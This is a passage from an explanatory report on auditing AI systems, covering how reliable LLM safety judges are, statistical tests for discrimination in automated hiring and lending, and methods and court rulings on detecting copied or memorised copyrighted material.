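Newer models may explain part of the difference, since the judges in the less favourable studies all date from 2025 or earlier. The questions were also narrower. It is easier to tell from the text whether a chatbot manipulated the user in a specified way than whether a piece of financial advice is "safe". Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges specific questions like this, such as whether a reply contains misinformation.

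Researchers can also raise agreement through their choice of cases. *When Safety Speaks a Language* reports about 94% agreement between judges and people on samples of 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies per language. A balanced sample like this makes a judge look more reliable than it would be where harm is rare, because false alarms can then easily outnumber real violations.

In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) had experts label replies to questions about human rights, then compared four language-model judges with the experts on the replies that clearly upheld or clearly violated a right. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash all did well, with weighted F1 scores of about 0.89. These scores exclude borderline replies, which the researchers tested separately. Of the 711 replies that the experts had labelled partly aligned with human rights, GPT-4o mini labelled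 62% as violations, while Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, labelled only 9% as violations under the same instructions.

A language model can score well on average as a judge and still miss most violations. On the clear cases, Fanar missed 74% of the violations but had a weighted F1 of 0.82, because that score gives more weight to the more common label and most replies respected human rights. Fanar also refused to grade many replies, especially those that violated rights.

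### Whether a judge follows the written policy

High agreement doesn't show that a judge has applied the rubric, because most rubrics describe rules that the model already learned in training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly on users' requests. The judges' average accuracy on an ordinary safety policy was about the same whether or not they received it.

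The researchers then changed the rules. Under one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about a sensitive subject was unsafe. On requests in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%. When the researchers kept the same rules but asked for category "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. They could evidently apply much of the new policy, but the word "safe" made them revert to the standard from their training.

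Most judges had no trouble applying an absurd rule that made only ball sports unsafe. The exceptions, which included the Claude models, misjudged 15% to 45% of the dangerous requests that had nothing to do with sport.

A refund policy, like the ball-sports rule, doesn't conflict with safety training, so a judge has a good chance of following it. A charity that wants its chatbot to discuss overdoses frankly with drug users has more reason to worry that the judge won't follow its policy. An organisation can test this by reversing a rule in the rubric and counting how many verdicts change.

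Judges made better use of facts they didn't already know. When Alloula and colleagues added explanations of slang and events from after July 2024, the average F1 score on requests that referred to them rose by 0.06. Such explanations could help with slang that a judge has never learned, if somebody at the company knows the slang and writes the explanation.

### Judges that grade their own relatives

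Companies often use a judge from the same model family as the chatbot it evaluates. *EvalSafetyGap* describes this as a conflict of interest, because a judge may favour replies that resemble its own. Such self-preference is difficult to measure, because a model may also choose its own answer when that answer is better, or when it cannot tell which answer is better and guesses.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies of self-preference with a control group of comparable answers. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. Half of the results that had shown a bias were no longer statistically significant, though some evidence of bias remained.

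Studies of safety judges have not found clear favouritism either. Raad and colleagues report that judges agreed slightly less with the experts about replies from models in their own family, usually by one to three points, but the pattern was not uniform. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether simulated counsellors had harmed a client. The two judges agreed about as often on an OpenAI counsellor (60%) as on a Google one (62%). This is weak evidence against favouritism, because agreement rates don't show which judge was more lenient. The low agreement is more worrying, since for most of the counsellors it was not clearly better than a coin flip.

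*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* used a judge from a company whose models were not under test, which is an easy way to avoid the question of whether a judge favors its own company's models. Researchers can also add a second judge to see how much the results depend on the choice of judge. On the *ScopeBench* replies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 agreed with a kappa of 0.68.

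### Panels of judges

Testers sometimes combine several judges and take the majority verdict. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant assembled a panel of three language models, chosen partly because the models had opposing biases. One tended to pick the first reply shown and another the second. The panel was less sensitive to superficial wording than most single judges and agreed with people about as well as the best single judge, but apologies in the replies and the order of the replies still affected its judgments.

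A panel helped much less with the red-team replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. On some kinds of request, the four judges were almost unanimous but wrong. When three of them mislabelled a reply, the fourth usually did too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that if the judges apply different definitions of "safe", a majority vote picks the most common definition, which may not be the company's.

### Documenting a judge

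A kappa score alone leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know about a judge. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record of five cards with 45 questions. The cards cover the setting in which a company uses the judge, the criteria, the trial runs, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. The record includes the exact model version, the date of access and the full prompt, because a supplier can change a model without notice. It also covers whether the test set included hard cases, whether the results appear separately for different groups of cases, and what harm a wrong verdict could cause.

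The cards address researchers' common habit of citing an earlier study as proof that a judge works and then using the judge on a different task. Chehbouni and colleagues advise running a small pilot for each new use, with a random sample of cases and a set of deliberately difficult ones. The retailer's pilot could include replies that state the right refund period but omit a condition, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the judge they examined most closely was worse at noticing omissions than at recognising what a reply contained.

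The proposal includes no test of whether completing the cards improves the judges. The cards also set no minimum level of agreement, so each company must still decide how many errors to accept.

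## Statistical tests for discrimination

A person or a language model can judge a single reply, but discrimination usually shows only when someone compares many decisions. An employer that rejects one woman may have a good reason, but if it rejects women twice as often as men, the pattern needs an explanation. Testers therefore compare a system's past decisions about different groups, or send it pairs of applications that differ only in a name, sex or race. A program can do the arithmetic in seconds, but the result depends mostly on choices people make beforehand, such as which decisions to count together and what the system should have been predicting.

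### The impact ratio and the z-test

Tests for discrimination usually start with the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, a substantial disadvantage that a hiring procedure creates for a group.

A small employer can fall below 0.8 by chance. If it hires six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but one different decision in each group would have made the rates equal. Testers therefore add a two-sample z-test, which compares the gap between two selection rates with the gap that chance would typically produce:

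z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If both groups had the same underlying chance of selection, z would fall outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so testers usually treat a value outside that range as statistically significant. The small employer's z is 0.9. With 500 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, it would be 6.3.

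The z-test has the opposite weakness, because a trivial gap can be statistically significant at a very large employer. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% give a z of about 14 but an impact ratio of 0.98. US practice is therefore to look for both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap.

An employer can pass the four-fifths rule despite a large gap between groups. If it selects 90% of men and 75% of women, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold, but it rejects women two and a half times as often as men.

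### Adding up different jobs

Suppose an employer uses the same screening tool for finance and warehouse jobs, and each job attracts 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B.

| Job | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 0.67 for group B | 6.3 |
| Warehouse | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) | 0.67 for group A | 6.3 |
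| Both jobs together | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 1.00 | 0 |

The tool steers one group towards finance jobs and the other towards warehouse jobs, but an auditor who combines the results for both jobs will find no difference between the groups.

The company pymetrics screened job applicants with online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role from random people in its database, then used the model to choose which applicants to recommend. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

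Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, an impact ratio of about 0.90. The study also reports a lower ratio for Black applicants, 0.839, which is an average across positions. In each position, the comparison group is whichever group the model recommended most often. White applicants were not always that group, so their own average is 0.962 instead of 1. Both ratios for Black applicants are above 0.8, so they pass the four-fifths rule.

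The researchers then tested each position separately, as US guidelines direct. They had enough data on race to do this for Black applicants in 772 positions. In 136 of them, or 17.6%, the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. With hundreds of tests, some of these results will be significant by chance. After a standard correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%, 82 positions remained, or 10.6%.

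These 82 positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications. After the correction, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact against Asian applicants, and those positions received 14.74% of all applications from Asian applicants.

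Grouping similar jobs also hid most of the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants narrowly passed at 0.81, but 15 of the 48 positions failed before the correction and eight failed after it.

Disparities appeared when real people applied, even though the games did not collect names and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. The data are not enough to determine the cause, but the disparities are a good reason to repeat a test after launch instead of relying on one from development.

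The study has important gaps. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, which probably led the researchers to undercount the positions with adverse impact. They did not know how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. They studied only one supplier, whose games differ from the CV screening that many other companies sell.

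Bommasani and colleagues also found a harm that no comparison of groups can detect. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, which is more than chance would produce if each model decided independently. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions were independent. People rejected everywhere need not share a race or sex, so every employer could pass the four-fifths rule while the same individuals never reached a human recruiter.

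### An audit of a whole hiring process

At pymetrics, the hidden differences were between jobs. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) found similar differences between levels of pay and types of contract in an audit of Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches jobseekers with employers. The agency's staff search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, then choose whom to shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022.

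Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those shares give an impact ratio of about 0.93, though the balance between women and men was less even on the shortlists.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
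| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women fared worst in full-time and mid-salary jobs. The agency also matched them with vacancies that paid an average of €1,147 a year less than those matched with men. Women had lower-paid matches in 15 of 20 sectors, so differences in the sectors where women and men worked do not fully explain the gap.

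People over 55 made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were absent from the agency's data. An impact ratio cannot reveal this, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate. Only a comparison with the local population exposed the gap. The agency may have failed to reach older people, or someone may have removed them from the data.

Galdón-Clavell could not determine whether the software or the staff caused the disparities. TalentClue keeps its ranking method secret, and the agency did not record which search terms its staff used or why they excluded candidates. The data also lack candidates' qualifications and experience, which might explain some of the disparities. A jobseeker left off a shortlist suffers the same loss whether the software or the staff caused it, but a test of TalentClue alone would have missed any part the staff played.

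The result of an audit can also depend on its date. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although nobody had recorded a deliberate attempt to fix it. Both rates roughly halved over the same period, so the narrower gap may partly reflect tougher competition for places. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring on top of periodic audits. The recommendation fits the evidence, but Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an AI auditing firm that could gain business from it.

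### Changing only one attribute

Comparisons of groups don't rule out relevant differences between the applicants. A matched-pair test avoids this problem by submitting two applications that are identical except for one attribute, such as a name that suggests a different race, and checking whether the decision changes. Economists have long done this with real employers. In the largest such study, which Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed, researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. They found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of the positions.

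With software, a tester can run thousands of pairs in an afternoon. Suppose 1,000 pairs produce these results:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions advance | 300 |
| Neither version advances | 645 |
| Only the version with a white-sounding name advances | 40 |
| Only the version with a Black-sounding name advances | 15 |

The selection rates are 34% and 31.5%, so the impact ratio is 0.93. An ordinary z-test gives a z-score of 1.2. The tool would pass both tests, even though changing the name changed 55 decisions. A language model might change some decisions between two runs of the same application, but random changes should favour each name about equally often. A split as uneven as 40 to 15 would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tests. Matched pairs can therefore reveal a bias too small for a group comparison to detect.

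*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) extends the idea to past decisions. Its program replaces an applicant's protected attributes, and any other listed features that closely track them, with those of the advantaged group. It then scores the application again and reports how much the score changed. Reviewers could use the results to find people the system may have wronged, which an impact ratio cannot do. In a test on US census data, reviewing 5% of the decisions found 55% of the people who lost out because of those attributes, compared with only 6% when decisions were chosen by the person's group.

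Barach counts a decision as biased if it changes when the program replaces the attributes, so the experiment measured how well the program finds bias by its own definition. The experiment did not compare the program's findings with the views of lawyers or applicants. It also used census data, which contain no hiring decisions, and treated an income above $50,000 as a successful application.

Matched-pair tests miss discrimination that works through anything the tester leaves unchanged. A tool that rejects everyone with a two-year employment gap will reject both versions of a carer's application, so the test will find no difference. A name swap could not test the games at pymetrics, which had no name to change. It also leaves the applicant's dialect unchanged, yet toxicity classifiers have treated harmless African American English as offensive. In Barach's experiments, correcting the flagged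 decisions raised the impact ratio, but not enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule, because features Barach classed as merit, such as education and working hours, also differed between groups.

A name can suggest a person's age or social class as well as their race, so testers need many names for each group to avoid measuring a reaction to one particular name.

### Why error rates cannot all be equal

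Neither the impact ratio nor a matched-pair test measures whether the decisions were correct. A bank that uses software to predict which borrowers will default might instead compare the software's mistakes across groups. It could check that, in each group, the software misses the same share of defaulters, wrongly flags the same share of good borrowers, and is equally likely to be right when it flags someone. The software usually can't meet all three conditions if one group defaults more often than the other.

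In this example, software flags borrowers it predicts will default, in two groups of 1,000 people each. The base rate, or share who will default, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups the software misses 20% of defaulters and has a precision of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the people it flags will default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
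| Good borrowers wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| All good borrowers | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A good borrower in group A is four times as likely to lose a loan as a good borrower in group B. Adjusting the software cannot remove this difference while its precision and miss rate stay equal. If b is the base rate, m the miss rate and v the precision, the software correctly flags a share b(1 − m) of the whole group. For every correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of good borrowers, 1 − b, gives:

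false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same in both groups but b differs, the false-positive rates must differ too. The exception is software that never flags a good borrower, because v is then 1 and both false-positive rates are zero.

The bank could instead equalise the false-positive rates and give up equal precision. If it let the software wrongly flag 20% of good borrowers in group B, the software would wrongly flag 160 people, the same as the number of defaulters it correctly flags. A flag would then be right 80% of the time in group A and 50% in group B.

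A loan applicant who would have repaid has most reason to care about the false-positive rate, while the bank has most reason to care about precision. A company that may choose its own measure can pick one its system passes, and a report that lists only that measure will show no problem.

If the bank has charged group A higher interest, its own policy may have caused some of the defaults reflected in that group's base rate. A bank also never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, just as an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have worked. So the correct answers needed for these measures are often missing for the people a wrong decision harms.

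### Predicting the wrong thing

Software can predict something accurately for every group and still discriminate if its developers chose the wrong thing to predict. The best-known example is an algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra medical help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care.

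Sick people generally need more care and so cost more, but the US health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm used cost as a proxy for illness, so it gave Black patients lower scores than white patients at the same level of illness. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those patients from about 18% to 47%.

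The algorithm's cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so it would have passed a test of predictive value. It would also have passed a matched-pair test, because it did not use race as an input. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with medical records, which gave them a measure of illness that did not depend on spending.

The same mistake is possible in hiring. The pymetrics models looked for people who resembled a company's current employees, and such people would not necessarily do the job well. If the company had rarely hired older workers, a model that also rarely chose them would score as accurate on a test that compares its choices with the existing staff.

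### What courts have to decide

Testing each job separately exposed the disparities at pymetrics, but splitting up the data can also make a disparity disappear. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women, an impact ratio of about 0.80. Statisticians found no significant bias against women in any department when they looked at each one separately. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In figures for six departments, one admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male applicants, but only 108 women had applied there, compared with 825 men.

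*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) uses this case to illustrate conditional demographic disparity. This measure compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of those who succeeded, among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Women made up 46% of the rejected applicants in the six departments and 32% of the successful ones. After adjustment for department, the figures were 40% and 42%, a slight advantage for women.

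Whether the second comparison is fairer depends on why the departments differ. It seems fairer if women simply preferred subjects with more competition for places. If the university had given those subjects fewer places because women chose them, taking account of department would hide the discrimination. The admissions data do not show which explanation is correct.

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law deliberately leaves such questions to judges. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The law forbids this unless the rule serves a legitimate aim in a necessary and proportionate way. A judge has to decide whom the rule affects, which groups to compare, how serious the disadvantage is, what evidence counts and whether the justification is good enough. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality".

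European judges have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. One case concerned a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years' service. Under that rule, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women qualified, and the European Court of Justice considered the gap too small to show indirect discrimination. Another case concerned a promotion rule in the Bavarian civil service that disadvantaged part-time staff. The court looked only at that group and, because 87% of them were women, found that the rule discriminated unless the employer could justify it.

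The choice of comparison can decide a case. Some courts have in effect tested whether the protected group makes up most of the people harmed. This works reasonably well for women, who are about half the population, but gives minorities little protection. Suppose a company has 100 white employees and ten Black ones, and a new rule harms ten of each. Black employees are not a majority of those harmed, so the rule passes, even though it harms 100% of Black employees and 10% of white employees.

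Wachter and colleagues want courts to compare the people who lose out with the people who benefit. They want software to produce these comparisons routinely, as an "early warning system" for companies and as evidence for judges. Their measure gives the size of a disparity but has no pass mark. They object to developers setting one, because they think that decision belongs to courts and regulators, not private companies.

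This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves companies with considerable power. As Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, the company that runs a system may be the only one with the data and skills to produce the statistics. It can choose which factors to take into account before a judge sees any figures, and the draft EU standard on bias would also give companies a say in which biases count. A court could limit this power by ordering the company to release the underlying data. But people would first have to suspect discrimination, and someone rejected by an algorithm may never learn that others with similar qualifications were accepted.

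US law has relied more on numbers, but a low impact ratio has never been enough to prove a case. After a worker shows that a particular practice caused a disparity, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have harmed the group less.

The Justice Department now wants to make such cases much harder to win. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they can make an employer liable for unequal results without regard to its likely intent. It says this pushes employers to make decisions based on race to avoid unequal results. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion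 exam after white firefighters did better than others. The opinion would let employers defend a practice merely by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose.

The opinion does not have the force of law, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers that workers can still sue over disparate impact. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could continue to use the guidelines. If the guidelines are withdrawn, an automated check with a built-in threshold of 0.8 would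 run as before, but a pass or a fail would mean less in a federal case.

### New York City's audit law

New York City has gone furthest in making the impact ratio a legal duty. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires employers that rely heavily on software in hiring or promotion decisions to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

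The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The city sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though someone might use that figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

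The rules allow a supplier to combine data from several employers for one audit. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's example also appears to merge different positions and employers. An auditor who followed it could report a ratio of 1.00 for the tool that favours group A in finance and group B in the warehouse. The researchers recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for every position.

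Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, who checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only about 5%. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because an employer with a poor result has good reason not to publish it. A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the law applies only if the software carries enough weight in the decision. Employers judge that for themselves, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company without a published audit is exempt, has decided that it is exempt or is ignoring the law.

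The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to find out which. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 possible violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

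The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, which the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced. It also relied heavily on complaints, which are a poor way to find violations of this law because applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain.

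Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department did too little to check the bias audits themselves. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Closer checks could catch missing reports and wrong calculations, but an auditor can follow the city's example correctly and still miss discrimination in individual jobs.

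## Detecting copied and protected material

A check for copying compares a system's output with a work from outside the system, unlike tests for discrimination, which compare the system's decisions with one another.

Suppose the retailer's chatbot also writes bedtime stories for customers who buy toys. The retailer may want to know whether a story repeats text from an existing book, whether it is similar enough to a book to infringe copyright, or whether the language model's developer used a particular book in training. These questions need different methods because a story can infringe copyright without repeating any sentences from a book, and a developer can train a model on a book that the model never repeats.

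### Matching text, sound and code

To find repeated text, a developer can index every run of 50 consecutive words in a collection of protected books. A program then looks up each 50-word run of a new output in the index and flags any match. This check is fast and takes little computing power, even for a large collection.

Suppose a protected children's story contains the sentence "On the night the lamp failed, Mara rowed out to the wreck with her father's compass in her teeth," and a chatbot writes, "When the light went out that evening, Mara took the boat to the sinking ship, gripping her dad's compass between her teeth." The two sentences share at most two words in a row. If the chatbot retells the whole story this way, with the same heroine, scenes and ending, the program doesn't flag it, although the author would have a strong case for infringement. But it does flag a review that quotes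 60 words of the story to criticise its style, even though such quotation is usually lawful.

Copyright law in the US and the EU sets no number of words above which copying becomes unlawful, so whoever builds a filter has to choose one. A filter that flags any ten-word match would flag more short quotations and stock phrases than one with a higher threshold, and would still miss a retelling in different words.

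Small edits also defeat the 50-word rule. If someone copies 400 words and changes one word in every 40, no unbroken run is longer than 39 words. Comparing five-word runs works much better. The text contains 396 of them, and each of the ten changes spoils five, so 346 (87%) still match. The retailer could flag any output in which more than half of the five-word runs match a single work. That rule would catch lightly edited copies and pass the review if the quotation were only a small part of it, but it would also pass a long reply that included an entire short poem.

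To detect copied music and images, programs compare fingerprints, which are compact summaries of features such as a recording's pattern of frequencies. A fingerprint can still match after the volume or file format changes. Someone who copies computer code can defeat exact matching by renaming the variables, so some detectors replace all names with placeholders before comparing. This also makes unrelated programs look more alike, because there are only a few sensible ways to write a simple function.

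### How much text models have memorised

Matching can also show how much protected text a model is able to reproduce. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it, a tester can give it a passage from a book and calculate the probability that it will continue with the exact words of the original. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of an exact continuation of *n* tokens is the product of the probabilities of the correct ones:

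P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 99%, it will reproduce a 50-token passage exactly about 61% of the time. At 90% per token, it will do so about 0.5% of the time. A model can therefore predict a passage quite well and still almost never repeat it word for word.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of 200 books 14 models had memorised, in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers could extract almost the whole novel from its first few words. They conclude that both sides in copyright lawsuits make overly sweeping claims.

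Averaging over many books would hide this result, and a developer who tested only a few obscure novels might find no copying. The experiments also measure what someone can extract deliberately. Few customers type the opening words of a novel to get the rest, so the results don't show how often ordinary users receive copied text.

### Judging similarity

*CopyBench* (2024), a benchmark based on popular copyrighted fiction, tests for both repeated text and the kind of copying in the story about Mara. It counts near-identical passages as literal copying. To test for non-literal copying, it prompts a model to write an original story, then compares the events and characters with those of the source. Even small models that rarely repeated text sometimes reused events and characters, and methods that block copying while a model writes mainly reduced literal copying. The benchmark also measures fluency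 and recall of facts, because a model that writes gibberish could otherwise get a perfect score.

Programs can compare meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network calculates so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. The retelling of Mara's story would probably score high. So might another author's independent story about a lighthouse keeper's daughter and a shipwreck. That story is lawful because copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. If the two stories have the same score, no threshold can separate them.

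An LLM judge can receive instructions to ignore shared ideas. *CopyJudge* (2025) uses this approach for images and borrows its steps from a test in US law. The program breaks a picture down into its elements, sets aside those that copyright doesn't protect and compares the rest. Several vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, debate the comparison and produce a similarity score. If *f* is the score for a generated image *x* and a protected image *y*, the program reports infringement when

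f(x, y) > γ

where γ is a threshold. The formula looks more precise than the law behind it. US courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" and have no numerical cut-off, so the developer's choice of γ decides the close cases.

*CopyJudge* also assumes that the image's creator had access to the original. Someone who independently draws a similar picture doesn't infringe copyright, so a high score doesn't establish infringement without proof of access. US courts often leave similarity to jurors, who compare the works as ordinary observers. The best way to validate an automated judge would therefore be to have lay jurors and copyright lawyers assess the same pairs of images, including many that share only a subject or a style. LLM judges of harmful text can change their verdicts when only the style of a reply changes, and a judge of copying may have the same weakness.

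### Was a work used in training?

Membership inference tries to establish from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a particular text. The simplest version relies on the tendency of models to predict their training text better than other text. A tester calculates the average loss, which is low when the model predicts each token well:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model's loss on a text is below a threshold, the tester concludes that the model was trained on that text. But a model also has low loss on clichés, legal boilerplate and simple sentences, even in documents it was not trained on.

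In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. They used models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so they could check the results against the actual training data. The models had between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. In most settings, the methods barely did better than random guessing.

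The researchers give two main reasons why it is hard to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. Developers train large models on a huge amount of text and go through it only a few times, so a single document leaves little trace. The line between texts inside and outside the training data is also unclear. If 200 newspapers print the same agency report and the training data include 199 of the copies, the last copy counts as unseen even though the model was trained on the same words. The detection methods were also very sensitive to small changes in a text, which is a serious problem for an author whose edition differs slightly from the one in the training data.

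More recent studies are somewhat more favourable. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) found that the approach can work when testers combine evidence from many documents, so a publisher with thousands of articles has a better chance than the author of one short story. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) presents a method that needs only a model's written output. Testers ask the model to continue a passage several times and measure how much of the wording matches the real continuation. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tested more powerful methods that need more computation, and they did better than chance but had limited success.

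A detection method can do better than chance and still be too unreliable to prove that a developer used a particular text. An author who accuses a developer needs to know how often the method wrongly reports that a text was in the training data. Measuring this error rate requires similar texts that were definitely not in the training data, and outsiders can rarely be sure which texts those are for a commercial model. The developer's own records are much better evidence. Long exact passages in a model's output are also good evidence, although the model may have learned them from copies or quotations elsewhere. A model's failure to repeat a book is poor evidence that the developer never used it.

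### What the courts examined

Courts have considered some questions that no detector measures. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, in its case against OpenAI over lyrics by nine German authors. GEMA argued that OpenAI's chatbot reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple requests, according to *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

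A matching program with the lyrics in its database could have found those replies. But in *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court also held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a form that could be reproduced, and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law. An output filter can keep the lyrics from users, but it doesn't remove them from the model.

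The European Audiovisual Observatory points out that the ruling concerns only nine songs. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and the appeal was still open at the end of July 2026.

That month the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose software generates music. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a German news report, says the case covered six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. That admission establishes use far more conclusively than membership inference could. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a journalists' union branch, reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an inexact copy. The court found infringement in the model's training, memorisation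 and outputs, and in offering the model. This ruling was not final either.

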